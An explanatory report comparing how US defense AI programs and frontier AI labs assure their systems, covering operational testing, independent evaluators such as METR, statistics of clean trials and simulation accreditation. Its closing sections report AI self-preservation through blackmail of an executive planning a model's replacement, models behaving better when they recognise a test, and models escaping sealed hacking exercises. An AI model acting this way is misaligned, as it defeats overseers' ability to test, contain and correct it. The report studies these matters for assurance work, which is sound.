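# Which Assurance Practices Transfer Between Defense AI Programs and Frontier AI Labs

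## What assurance means in defense programs and in frontier AI labs

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system will do what it should without causing unacceptable harm. Engineers developed it for aircraft, weapons and nuclear plants, where a failure can kill and the people who decide to use a machine often didn't build it. Defense programs and frontier AI labs now need it for artificial intelligence. Defense programs build or buy AI for military tasks, and those in the United States follow testing and approval rules developed over decades. Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose models. They have written most of their own rules, largely since 2023.

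Defense programs and frontier AI labs developed their assurance practices separately, but since 2025 the US military has been putting the labs' models on its own networks. Each side now has reason to ask which of the other's methods would work for it.

### The basic terms

A single military example is enough to explain the vocabulary. Suppose an air force wants software that marks every vehicle in drone video, so that an analyst doesn't have to watch hours of empty road. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017, built tools of this kind.

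*Verification* is checking that the tool meets its written specification, which will include numerical requirements. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for testing military AI in realistic conditions, includes three common measures. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the tool finds. Precision is the share of its marks that fall on a real vehicle. Accuracy is the share of all its judgments that are right. Suppose 100 of 10,000 image tiles show a vehicle, and the tool marks 120 tiles, 90 of them correctly. Its recall is 90 percent, its precision 75 percent and its accuracy 99.6 percent. The accuracy figure is misleading because so few tiles show a vehicle that software that never marked anything would score 99 percent. A contractor could therefore deliver a useless product that meets a specification based only on accuracy.

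*Validation* is checking that the tool serves its purpose in the conditions where people will use it. A tool may meet every performance requirement on summer footage and then fail over snow, against trucks under netting, or when the analyst using it has seen so many false marks that she ignores them all. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), calls it a certainty that fielded models will encounter conditions missing from their training data. Machine-learning engineers also use the term "validation dataset" for the data on which they tune a model during development, but good results on that data are not validation in the sense used here.

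*Accreditation* is an official decision that a simulation or system is acceptable for one stated use. No program can fly drones over every kind of terrain in every season, so developers use simulations to generate the missing footage. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) requires someone with the authority to approve such a simulation for a specific intended use. Approval for testing the tool over desert at noon does not cover testing it over a city at night.

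*Risk acceptance* is a named official's recorded decision to proceed with a known remaining risk. Military safety engineers treat risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and probability. If the tool sometimes labels a farm truck as a military one, that tendency is a hazard, and an attack on the farm truck is the mishap. The program can make the mishap less likely by retraining the model or requiring a second analyst to confirm each mark. Some risk will remain, and an official must either sign to accept it or refuse.

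Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked in the Pentagon's AI office, proposed a way to fit these pieces together in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. Developers start from a top-level claim that the system, when used within its "defined scope", will do what its users want and create no unacceptable risk. They break the claim into smaller ones, attach evidence to each, and submit the whole as an assurance case, often called a safety case in the safety field. The system counts as assured once the relevant stakeholders accept the case.

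The proposal calls for one argument because specialists working separately can each approve a system that is unsafe as a whole. Penetration testers may look only for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks only the mechanical parts, so nobody checks whether a slightly altered image can fool the model. The proposal leaves each organization with two hard decisions: how much risk is acceptable and who accepts it.

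### Who does what

In defense, work starts in a program office. Its manager answers for cost, schedule and performance to a milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether the program moves to its next stage. The contractor and government engineers first run developmental tests, which are mostly verification. Operational testing follows, with typical military users under realistic combat conditions. Each military department has an independent agency for this testing, and under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) that agency reports directly to the head of its service. For the drone tool, the agency would have ordinary analysts use it while an opposing force hid its trucks. It would also keep a set of test footage that the developers never see.

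The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sits above the service agencies. Congress created the office in 1983, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025. DOT&E chooses which programs to oversee, monitors their operational tests and reports on them independently.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issues guidance and methods for testing AI across the department. It also promotes AI, with a stated mission to "accelerate DoD adoption of data, analytics, and AI". These two jobs can conflict, so Kapusta and colleagues presented assurance as a way to field systems faster as well as more safely. In 2023 the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence and cybersecurity agency inside the Defense Department, set up an AI Security Center, which publishes guidance on protecting AI systems from theft and tampering. For the drone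 tool, the NSA's concern is whether an enemy can copy or corrupt it, not whether it can find trucks.

At frontier AI labs, internal safety teams do most of the assurance work. They test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and try to break the safeguards meant to block such help. Each lab publishes a frontier safety framework that lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and sets capability thresholds, the levels at which the lab must add stronger safeguards. The lab publishes its test results in a system card when it releases the model. The company's own leadership decides whether to release it.

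Some outside organizations also test models. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and reviews labs' safety claims. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The UK government founded its counterpart, the AI Security Institute, in 2023. Both government bodies test frontier models, often before release. None of the three has a position like DOT&E's. Their access depends largely on the labs' agreement, and a bad result from them does not by itself stop a release.

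### How the military came to run the labs' models

In July 2025 the CDAO (2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task with several steps. That December the War Department (2025), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models. Google's Gemini was the first available. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, both cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, followed on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

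James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the department had roughly 80,000 generative AI users when the administration took office. By September 2026, he said, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million used generative AI almost daily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported an official's higher figure, which is hard to reconcile with Mazol's total.

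Most of that use is office work, where a wrong answer usually wastes an hour of someone's time. The agreements of May 1, 2026 go beyond office work. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that would put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX had by then absorbed xAI, according to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office. Anthropic was absent after a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. One declared purpose of the agreements is to support warfighters' decisions in complex operations. That brings general-purpose models into the kind of work the military built its testing rules for.

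### A system for one mission, a model for any task

Those rules depend on a written statement of what the system is for. The drone tool has to find vehicles in video taken from certain heights and in certain weather. Its failures are also easy to list: it can miss a vehicle, mark something else as one, or answer too late. A frontier model can write software, summarize intelligence, explain chemistry and operate other programs, and its users will find tasks that its developers never considered. The top-level claim that Kapusta and colleagues proposed depends on a "defined scope", which a frontier model lacks until someone builds the model into a particular product.

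Labs cannot show that a model suits every purpose, so they test mainly for harms and try to show that a short list of severe outcomes is unlikely. They also publish documents on how their models should behave, and they can check a model against those. But an instruction to be honest or to refuse dangerous requests leaves far more to judgment than a required recall of 90 percent does.

The Pentagon recognized this problem in its own rules. When it issued Manual 5000.101 in December 2024, it excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them matured. The manual suited the drone tool but excluded the kind of model that the department made available to its whole workforce a year later. Defense practice was not fully settled for simpler AI either, despite its long history. The National Academies committee found in 2023 that the Air Force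 had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. The committee knew of only a few cases, such as Project Maven, in which AI had gone into a major program, and in those cases the military had added it after fielding, outside the usual acquisition process.

A buyer can still write requirements for a general model, though they tend to be of a different kind. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates" in contract files that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the clause was in the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Either way, testers could measure a refusal rate,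 but it would measure only how often the model complies, not whether its answers are good enough for a mission.

Defense programs and labs also work at different speeds. An aircraft or weapon can take several years after its first operational use to perform all its missions, so a year-long test program is tolerable. Labs release new models every few months, and a result for one version may not hold for the next. This difference has already strained the military's approval process. Officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT would soon join GenAI.mil. It arrived almost nine months later, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described as months of security testing.

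Defense programs and frontier labs face only partly the same adversaries. Military testers have to consider an enemy who shoots, jams radio signals and breaks into networks. The same enemy may also poison an AI model's training data or craft inputs that deceive it, and a painted plywood truck might be enough to deceive the drone tool. Labs worry about users who persuade a model to ignore its safeguards, and about thieves who want its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Unlike the drone tool, a frontier model may also be able to detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

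Finally, the buyer and the developer in a defense program are normally separate organizations. The government can make access a condition of the contract, and under Manual 5000.101 testers work with the program manager to obtain training data, trained parameters and training methods that way. A lab builds the model, tests it and approves its release, and most customers see none of that material. In defense contracts with frontier AI companies, the buyer is less clearly an outside check because it helps to shape the product. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of records, many of them heavily redacted. They show the companies building prototypes for warfighting, intelligence and logistics in close partnership with the military, and having a say in how the military uses them.

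### Four conditions for a practice to transfer

These differences do not rule out borrowing. They do mean that a practice has to meet four conditions on the side that receives it.

1. The failure that the practice catches exists there. A lab that serves its model from a data center gains little from tests against battlefield jamming. It does gain from secret test data, because a language model that has met the exam questions in training will score better than it deserves, just as a vehicle detector will on familiar footage.
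2. The information that the practice needs is available there. To know that test data are new to a model, a tester must know what the developer trained it on. A military test agency can obtain that through the contract. An outside evaluator of a frontier model usually cannot.
3. Someone there can act on the result. A poor operational test reaches an official who can hold back the program. A poor result from METR reaches the lab, which then decides for itself.
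4. The practice works at that side's pace. A year of trials makes sense for a sensor that will serve for twenty, and very little for a model that its maker will replace before the trials end.

The conditions apply to transfer in both directions, and a practice may suit one system in a department but not another. The labs' tests for help with biological weapons would be pointless for the drone tool but useful for a chatbot on a military network, which might give such help.

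Only the first condition depends mainly on the technology. Contracts, laws and budgets can change the other three, sometimes quickly. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand aimed at the second condition. The bill would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon who can access their model weights, and when their models have evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. Companies would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. Without such a law, the Pentagon has to negotiate for this information in each contract.

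## Testing by people independent of the developer

Congress wrote the core requirements for US operational testing into Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces, so a contractor cannot decline the test or choose a friendlier tester. The strictest rules apply to major defense acquisition programs, the Pentagon's most expensive purchases. Suppose the drone tool is part of one of these programs, for a new surveillance aircraft.

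### How an operational test runs

Early in development, the program office and a working group of testers and engineers write a test strategy that sets out what they will measure and what resources they will use. The service's independent test agency later writes a detailed plan for the operational test. Under Section 4171 of Title 10, the test cannot start until DOT&E has approved the plan, including its funding, in writing. Without this rule, a program that was late or over budget could recover time and money by shrinking the test.

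The plan has to set out how testers will answer questions about the mission, which they call critical operational issues. One for the drone tool might be whether a team of analysts can find and report enemy vehicles soon enough for a commander to act. A recall of 90 percent helps but isn't enough to answer that question, because the analysts may be too slow or may have stopped trusting the tool's marks. Testers judge whether the system is effective (typical users can accomplish the mission with it), suitable (they can keep it running with the training and maintenance they will actually have) and survivable (it keeps working under attack). They also judge weapons on lethality.

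Ordinary analysts then operate the tool. The law bars the contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test of a major program, except in jobs they would also do in combat, such as maintenance. An engineer who knows that the software struggles with long shadows would avoid them, perhaps without noticing.

Cyber testers also probe the system, usually in two stages. They first work with the system's defenders to list its weaknesses, and then a red team attacks it as an enemy would.

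DOT&E writes its own report on the results. In it, the Director must give an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether it confirmed that the system is effective and suitable for combat. The same report goes to the Secretary and the congressional defense committees. The Secretary may attach comments but may not change what the report says.

Until the committees have that report, the department may not take the program beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches that a factory builds while testing continues. The report doesn't have to be favorable, so a Secretary can still buy a system that DOT&E calls unsuitable, but only after Congress has learned why DOT&E objected. The restriction fits software badly because software such as a vehicle detector has no production line. If the Air Force bought a detector as a stand-alone program, the program might never reach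 the decision that the law controls.

### What Manual 5000.101 adds for AI

Manual 5000.101 keeps this sequence and adds rules for systems that learn from data. The Department of Defense divides a program's data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way. Testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves. It may not share any items with the other three, and it must include conditions that differ from the training data. The program manager and the test organizations also appoint a trusted agent to help build and maintain the test data. For the drone tool, the fourth set might include snow scenes, images taken through a muddy lens and a few corrupted files.

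Test data can be secret and still be poor, so the manual suggests measuring their quality by how much they differ from the training data and how closely they match the place where people will use the system. A large set of summer footage from one airfield could be entirely new to the developers but still do badly on the second measure.

Testers may examine the model alone, but they must also examine it inside the complete system, because compressing a model to fit a drone's onboard computer can change what it detects. They also study whether the person using the system can predict what it will do, notice when it goes wrong and react in time. Live fire testers, who study how systems survive attack, have to try poisoning the model's data and deceiving it with crafted inputs. Testing is meant to continue after the system is fielded, and the program has to decide in advance what will trigger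 a new round.

The manual took effect on December 9, 2024, and is still on the Pentagon's directives website with no notice of cancellation in its text. It still excludes generative AI, so testers of a chatbot on GenAI.mil have only the general rules for operational testing to follow. Congress began to address that gap in Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which directs the department to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. The section assigns this work to a cross-functional team rather than to DOT&E.

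### How outsiders get into a lab

No equivalent law gives METR a right to enter a frontier lab. Each lab decides whom to admit, what they may see and when, so the terms differ from one evaluation to the next. (Government testing before release, under the June 2026 executive order, is a separate arrangement.)

In the lightest form of independent testing, the tester has access only to the model. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks through an API, the connection that software developers use to reach a model remotely. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, so the test could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based that judgment partly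 on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader exercise, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies over a four-week window. The companies could redact information but had no right to approve the final report. They could also withdraw midway, which a program manager cannot do with DOT&E. The right to withdraw is a serious weakness in an independent test, because a company can use it when the early findings look bad.

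In October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, along with work by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company says it aims to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and that of its own staff. It also set conditions for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

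Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information and decides what falls into those categories. The company compares the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. METR also works on site, but it lacks an examiner's legal authority and is there at Anthropic's invitation.

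| | DOT&E, major program | METR's October 2026 review | METR team inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Federal law | Anthropic's consent | Anthropic's consent |
| What evaluators see | Realistic tests and the program's data | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal tools, much as the company's own risk assessors do |
| Control over the findings | Congress gets the same report as the Secretary | Anthropic could veto or redact | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
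| Power over release | No full production before the report | None | None |

### METR's October review

The review in the middle column shows what an outsider can learn from documents alone. It examined one section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), on the danger that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could cause a catastrophe. The section works much like a safety case, with eight claims supporting the conclusion that the risk is low.

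The first claim is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. The next three are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior, and that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts also poses little expected harm. The fifth and sixth claims concern safeguards, such as monitoring the models' work inside the company, which Anthropic expects would probably stop a dangerous model. The last two are that the company has considered the right threats and that nobody is likely to have misaligned a model deliberately.

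Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the Risk Report. They called the review relatively lightweight, and METR had agreed to it before Anthropic announced the deeper access. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but kept its conclusions.

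The reviewers' best guess was that, as Anthropic had concluded, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

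METR's reasons for agreeing with Anthropic about the July models matter more than the agreement itself, because they give the company little support for being sure about later models. Confidence that depends on limited capability lasts only until a more capable model arrives, while confidence in monitoring or training might carry over.

Jurkovic and colleagues could not establish whether the models were misaligned or how often the monitoring would catch a misaligned model, because answering either question would have required access to the models, the monitoring logs or new experiments. A reviewer who has only a report can judge whether its argument is coherent and whether the evidence it presents is strong enough, but has to trust the measurements. DOT&E would be in the same position if it read a contractor's test report without going to the test range.

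Deeper access led to a sharper disagreement on a different subject. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. By November, METR had seen a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a finding is useful because a lab's safeguards depend on its thresholds, and the lab has a commercial interest in not having crossed one.

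Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence behind that work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative to remove, it said, confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely and had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

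### How many clean trials are enough

Good access doesn't remove the problem of sample size. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

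Thirty drone flights without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10 percent. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials with no failures. A single failure in those 3,000 raises the bound to about 1 in 630, and testers would then need roughly 4,750 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back below 1 in 1,000.

A lab can run 3,000 automated trials on a chatbot overnight if a program can grade the answers, whereas no test range can fly 3,000 realistic missions for each version of a vehicle detector. But the lab may need a much lower failure rate. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests and answers a million requests a day fails 1,000 times a day. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million clean trials. The 38 tasks that METR gave Mythos 5 were meant to find the limits of its ability, not to estimate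 a failure rate. Even if a model passed all 38 trials in a test of its failure rate, the result would show only that the rate is below about 8 percent.

The formula assumes the trials are independent. Suppose 3,000 images come from 30 flights, 100 from each. Images from one flight share the same light, terrain and camera, so an error on one makes an error on the next more likely. If errors within a flight have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction from survey statistics divides the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. The 3,000 images are then equivalent to about 275 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent. Labs face the same problem when they produce thousands of test prompts by rewording a few dozen.

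The trials must also be a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the system. Testers often break this rule on purpose, because they find more faults by choosing hard cases. A clean run on hard cases is encouraging, but it gives no failure rate for ordinary use. An enemy who studies the drone tool will also choose the conditions that defeat it, and no sample drawn beforehand can represent those choices. If a model recognizes a test and behaves better during it, the trials don't sample its normal behavior, and adding more only makes the wrong estimate more precise. The count also applies to only one version of the system. After an update, testers can carry over the old trials only if they have reason to think that the relevant behavior did not change.

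### The defense model since 2025

Independent testing in defense has lost staff and coverage. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that were duplicative or not required by law, and to cut its civilian workforce. In its report on the fiscal year 2026 defense authorization bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the effects. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that DOT&E had less capacity to oversee testing and that its remaining staff had taken on more programs, including some in fields they did not know.

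According to GAO's staffing table, the office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives a higher starting figure, 126 positions with 106 filled, and the same low of 30. Land warfare had the largest cut in GAO's table, from 19 positions before the order to 5 in January 2026.

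DOT&E also shortened its oversight list, from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs left because the department had canceled or merged them, and others because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight. The shorter list did not make up for the lost staff. Before the order, there were about four programs on the list for each position in the four warfare areas, where most of the staff who follow individual programs work. In January 2026, there were about six. The position counts exclude military personnel and contract analysts.

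A work stoppage on an analyst support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, and a loss of secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programs.

Coverage is thinnest on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track for prototyping and fielding systems within about five years. DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programs. Some of its staff told GAO that the military services could use the fast track to avoid certain operational and live fire tests. Manual 5000.101 applies to AI systems on every acquisition pathway, but most fast-track programs have no DOT&E official checking whether they follow it.

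Hegseth argued that the office had grown beyond its legal duties. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that made it harder for the department to deploy the best systems quickly, and he estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. GAO agreed that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, and it did not show that a defective weapon had reached troops as a result. Its warning that weapons could arrive with undocumented shortcomings came from DOT&E staff, who know the work best but also have an interest in restoring their office. The staffing figures and the shorter list don't depend on that testimony, and they leave little doubt that each program now gets less scrutiny.

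In August 2026 the Pentagon also stopped publicly releasing DOT&E's test reports. Outside engineers, and labs that want to learn from military testing, lost their main source of information about the results.

### What a lab could adopt

Guaranteed access would be the easiest part of the defense model for labs to adopt. Anthropic already gives METR much of the access that a military tester gets by contract, so the practice is compatible with the pace of a lab's work. But METR has no assurance that its access will continue after an unwelcome finding. A lab could sign a multi-year agreement that it cannot end early, and a legislature could require labs to provide such access.

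Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But an annual audit cannot serve as a condition for releasing each model, because a lab may release several models between audits.

Legal independence is harder to copy, as DOT&E's recent history shows. Its statute protected the Director's right to report to Congress, but the Secretary could still remove most of the people who prepare those reports. GAO asked whether the Director has enough authority over staffing to provide the oversight Congress expects. An evaluator of frontier labs would need protection for its funding as well as its opinions, and the money should preferably come from a source other than the lab under review. EconoTimes reports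 that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by mid-December 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators, covering who pays them and what keeps them independent.

A lab could also let someone other than its managers choose the evaluator. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who can elect some of the company's directors. The trust may request an external review of the company's risk report but had not done so, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

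Labs have been least willing to share the power to delay a release, and the case for giving outsiders a full veto is currently weak. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that discussion of auditing and verification is more advanced than the science behind it. Companies don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could show to be true or false, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to do well on them. An evaluator with a veto would have to block or approve models largely on personal judgment.

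A more modest rule, modeled on Section 4171, wouldn't need settled science. A lab could commit not to release a major model until an independent evaluator's report has reached its board and a regulator, with a deadline of perhaps a few weeks so that the evaluator can't delay the release indefinitely. The lab could still release the model after a bad report, just as the Secretary can buy an unsuitable aircraft, but its directors would have read the objections first, and the regulator would know that they had.

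## Proving that a test environment is realistic and contained

Independent testers can still get a wrong answer if their test environment is unrealistic, and they can do real damage if it is not contained. In military testing, simulation engineers deal with realism and range safety officers deal with containment. Frontier labs had both problems at once in 2026, when models in supposedly sealed hacking exercises broke into real companies.

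### How the Pentagon accredits a simulation

The Department of Defense first issued Instruction 5000.61, its policy on checking simulations, in 1996 and last rewrote it in September 2024. Simulations that support operational and live fire tests also come under the department's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024). The manual replaced DOT&E memos going back to 2002.

Suppose testers want simulated footage of snow for the drone tool. They first write down the intended use, such as estimating the tool's recall on parked trucks in daylight. Programmers then verify the code by checking, for example, that shadows fall where the sun's position would put them and that the simulated camera has the same resolution as the real one. These checks can't establish that the simulated snow affects a vehicle detector the way real snow does.

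To show that a simulation is realistic, testers have to validate it against real flights. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that supports Pentagon testers, recommends deciding in advance which live and simulated runs to compare, then comparing them with formal statistical tests. Suppose a vehicle-detection tool finds 180 of 200 vehicles in simulated footage but only 140 of 200 in real footage. The gap of 20 percentage points is about five times its standard error, so the simulation makes the tool look better than it is. With only 20 vehicles in each set, the same gap (18 found against 14) could easily be chance, and a report of "no significant difference" would show only that the team had too little data.

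Testers also record the simulation's limits. For example, it may match reality for parked trucks but not for moving ones, which throw up snow. Any result for conditions where testers have no real data is an extrapolation.

In operational testing, the service's test agency then sets the acceptance criteria, makes its own assessment, and decides whether to accredit the simulation for that use. DOT&E guidance requires the agency to get DOT&E's agreement to its accreditation plan before carrying it out. Even an accredited simulation can't fully replace live testing. The briefing slides *The Importance of M&S in Operational Testing* (2016) cite a federal law that bars DOT&E from basing an operational assessment on simulation alone.

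### The F-35's simulator

Accreditation can take years, as it did for the F-35 fighter. Testers needed to know whether the aircraft could survive dense modern air defenses, and no open-air range had enough realistic threats to test this. They planned 64 missions in the Joint Simulation Environment, a government simulator at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. Pilots there sit in cockpits inside projection domes and fly against simulated enemies using the aircraft's real software.

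The Navy took on the simulator in 2015, after the program abandoned an earlier one from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's builder. Formal operational testing began in December 2018, and the Pentagon expected to decide on full-rate production in 2019. The live flights went ahead, but the simulator wasn't ready because engineers still had to model the aircraft's sensors and the enemy's weapons and check the results against flight data. Pilots finished the 64 missions in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. By then, Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 900 aircraft under the rules for low-rate production, so the late simulator delayed the evaluation far more than the purchases.

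The Navy has since used the simulator to train pilots, and the Air Force has set out to build its own versions in California and Nevada. The validation done for the 2023 missions doesn't automatically cover these uses, because training is a different purpose and newer F-35s have different processors and software. Engineers therefore have to repeat some of it.

### AI pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A let engineers compare simulation with flight much more quickly. It is an F-16 that software can fly, and the Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses it as a test aircraft. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had first set AI pilots against each other in simulation. In August 2020 the winning program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, but the simulation gave it perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real aircraft has.

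AI pilots first flew the X-62A in December 2022, against simulated opponents. The team had no major problems but found differences from the simulated results. Engineers corrected the software and kept testing, changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights that ended in September 2023. That September, the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it at speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but did not need to during the dogfights.

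Twenty-one failure-free flights of a single version would show only that its failure rate was below about 13 percent, and this software changed constantly. The flights were more useful for finding errors in the simulation, which engineers could fix before training the next version.

The Air Force has since moved on to uncrewed aircraft. Two prototypes of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, made their first flights in August and October 2025. No safety pilot is aboard to switch the software off, so people and equipment on the range have to do that job.

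### Keeping a test inside its range

Before a missile or drone flies, range safety staff work out where it could come down if it failed at any point in the flight, and they keep ships and aircraft out of that area. The Range Commanders Council, which writes common standards for US military ranges, limits expected casualties among the general public to one per 10,000 missions.

During the flight, a range safety officer tracks the vehicle and can end the mission without the program manager's permission if the vehicle approaches the boundary. On many vehicles, the command goes to a separate termination system with its own receiver and battery, so a fault in the flight computer can't block it. Staff test that link beforehand and hold the launch if the test fails or a fishing boat strays into the closed area. In air combat training, anyone in the fight can similarly stop it by calling "knock it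 off" over the radio.

The boundary of a cyber range is the edge of its network. The Pentagon's National Cyber Range gives each exercise an isolated network and wipes the equipment afterward so malicious code doesn't survive into the next one. Staff can check the isolation by trying to reach outside addresses from every machine inside.

### Models that recognize a test

With language models, evaluation awareness adds an error that no amount of work on the scenery will remove.

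*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. Each model's score is how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of human judges scored 0.92. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit. That figure is a minimum, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

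A model can behave very differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. They also asked the model to consider whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it said it was being tested.

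Those two rates show how misleading a test result can be. Let *r* be the share of test runs that a model recognizes as tests, *a* its rate of misbehavior when it takes a situation to be real, and *b* its rate when it takes it to be a test. The test will measure

*r* × *b* + (1 − *r*) × *a*

If *a* is 55.1 percent, *b* is 6.5 percent and the model recognizes 80 percent of the runs as tests, testers would measure a rate of about 16 percent, less than a third of the rate in situations the model took to be real. This example assumes that the model's belief causes the difference between *a* and *b*. Lynch and colleagues could not be sure of that, because the runs in which the model suspected a test may have differed in other ways.

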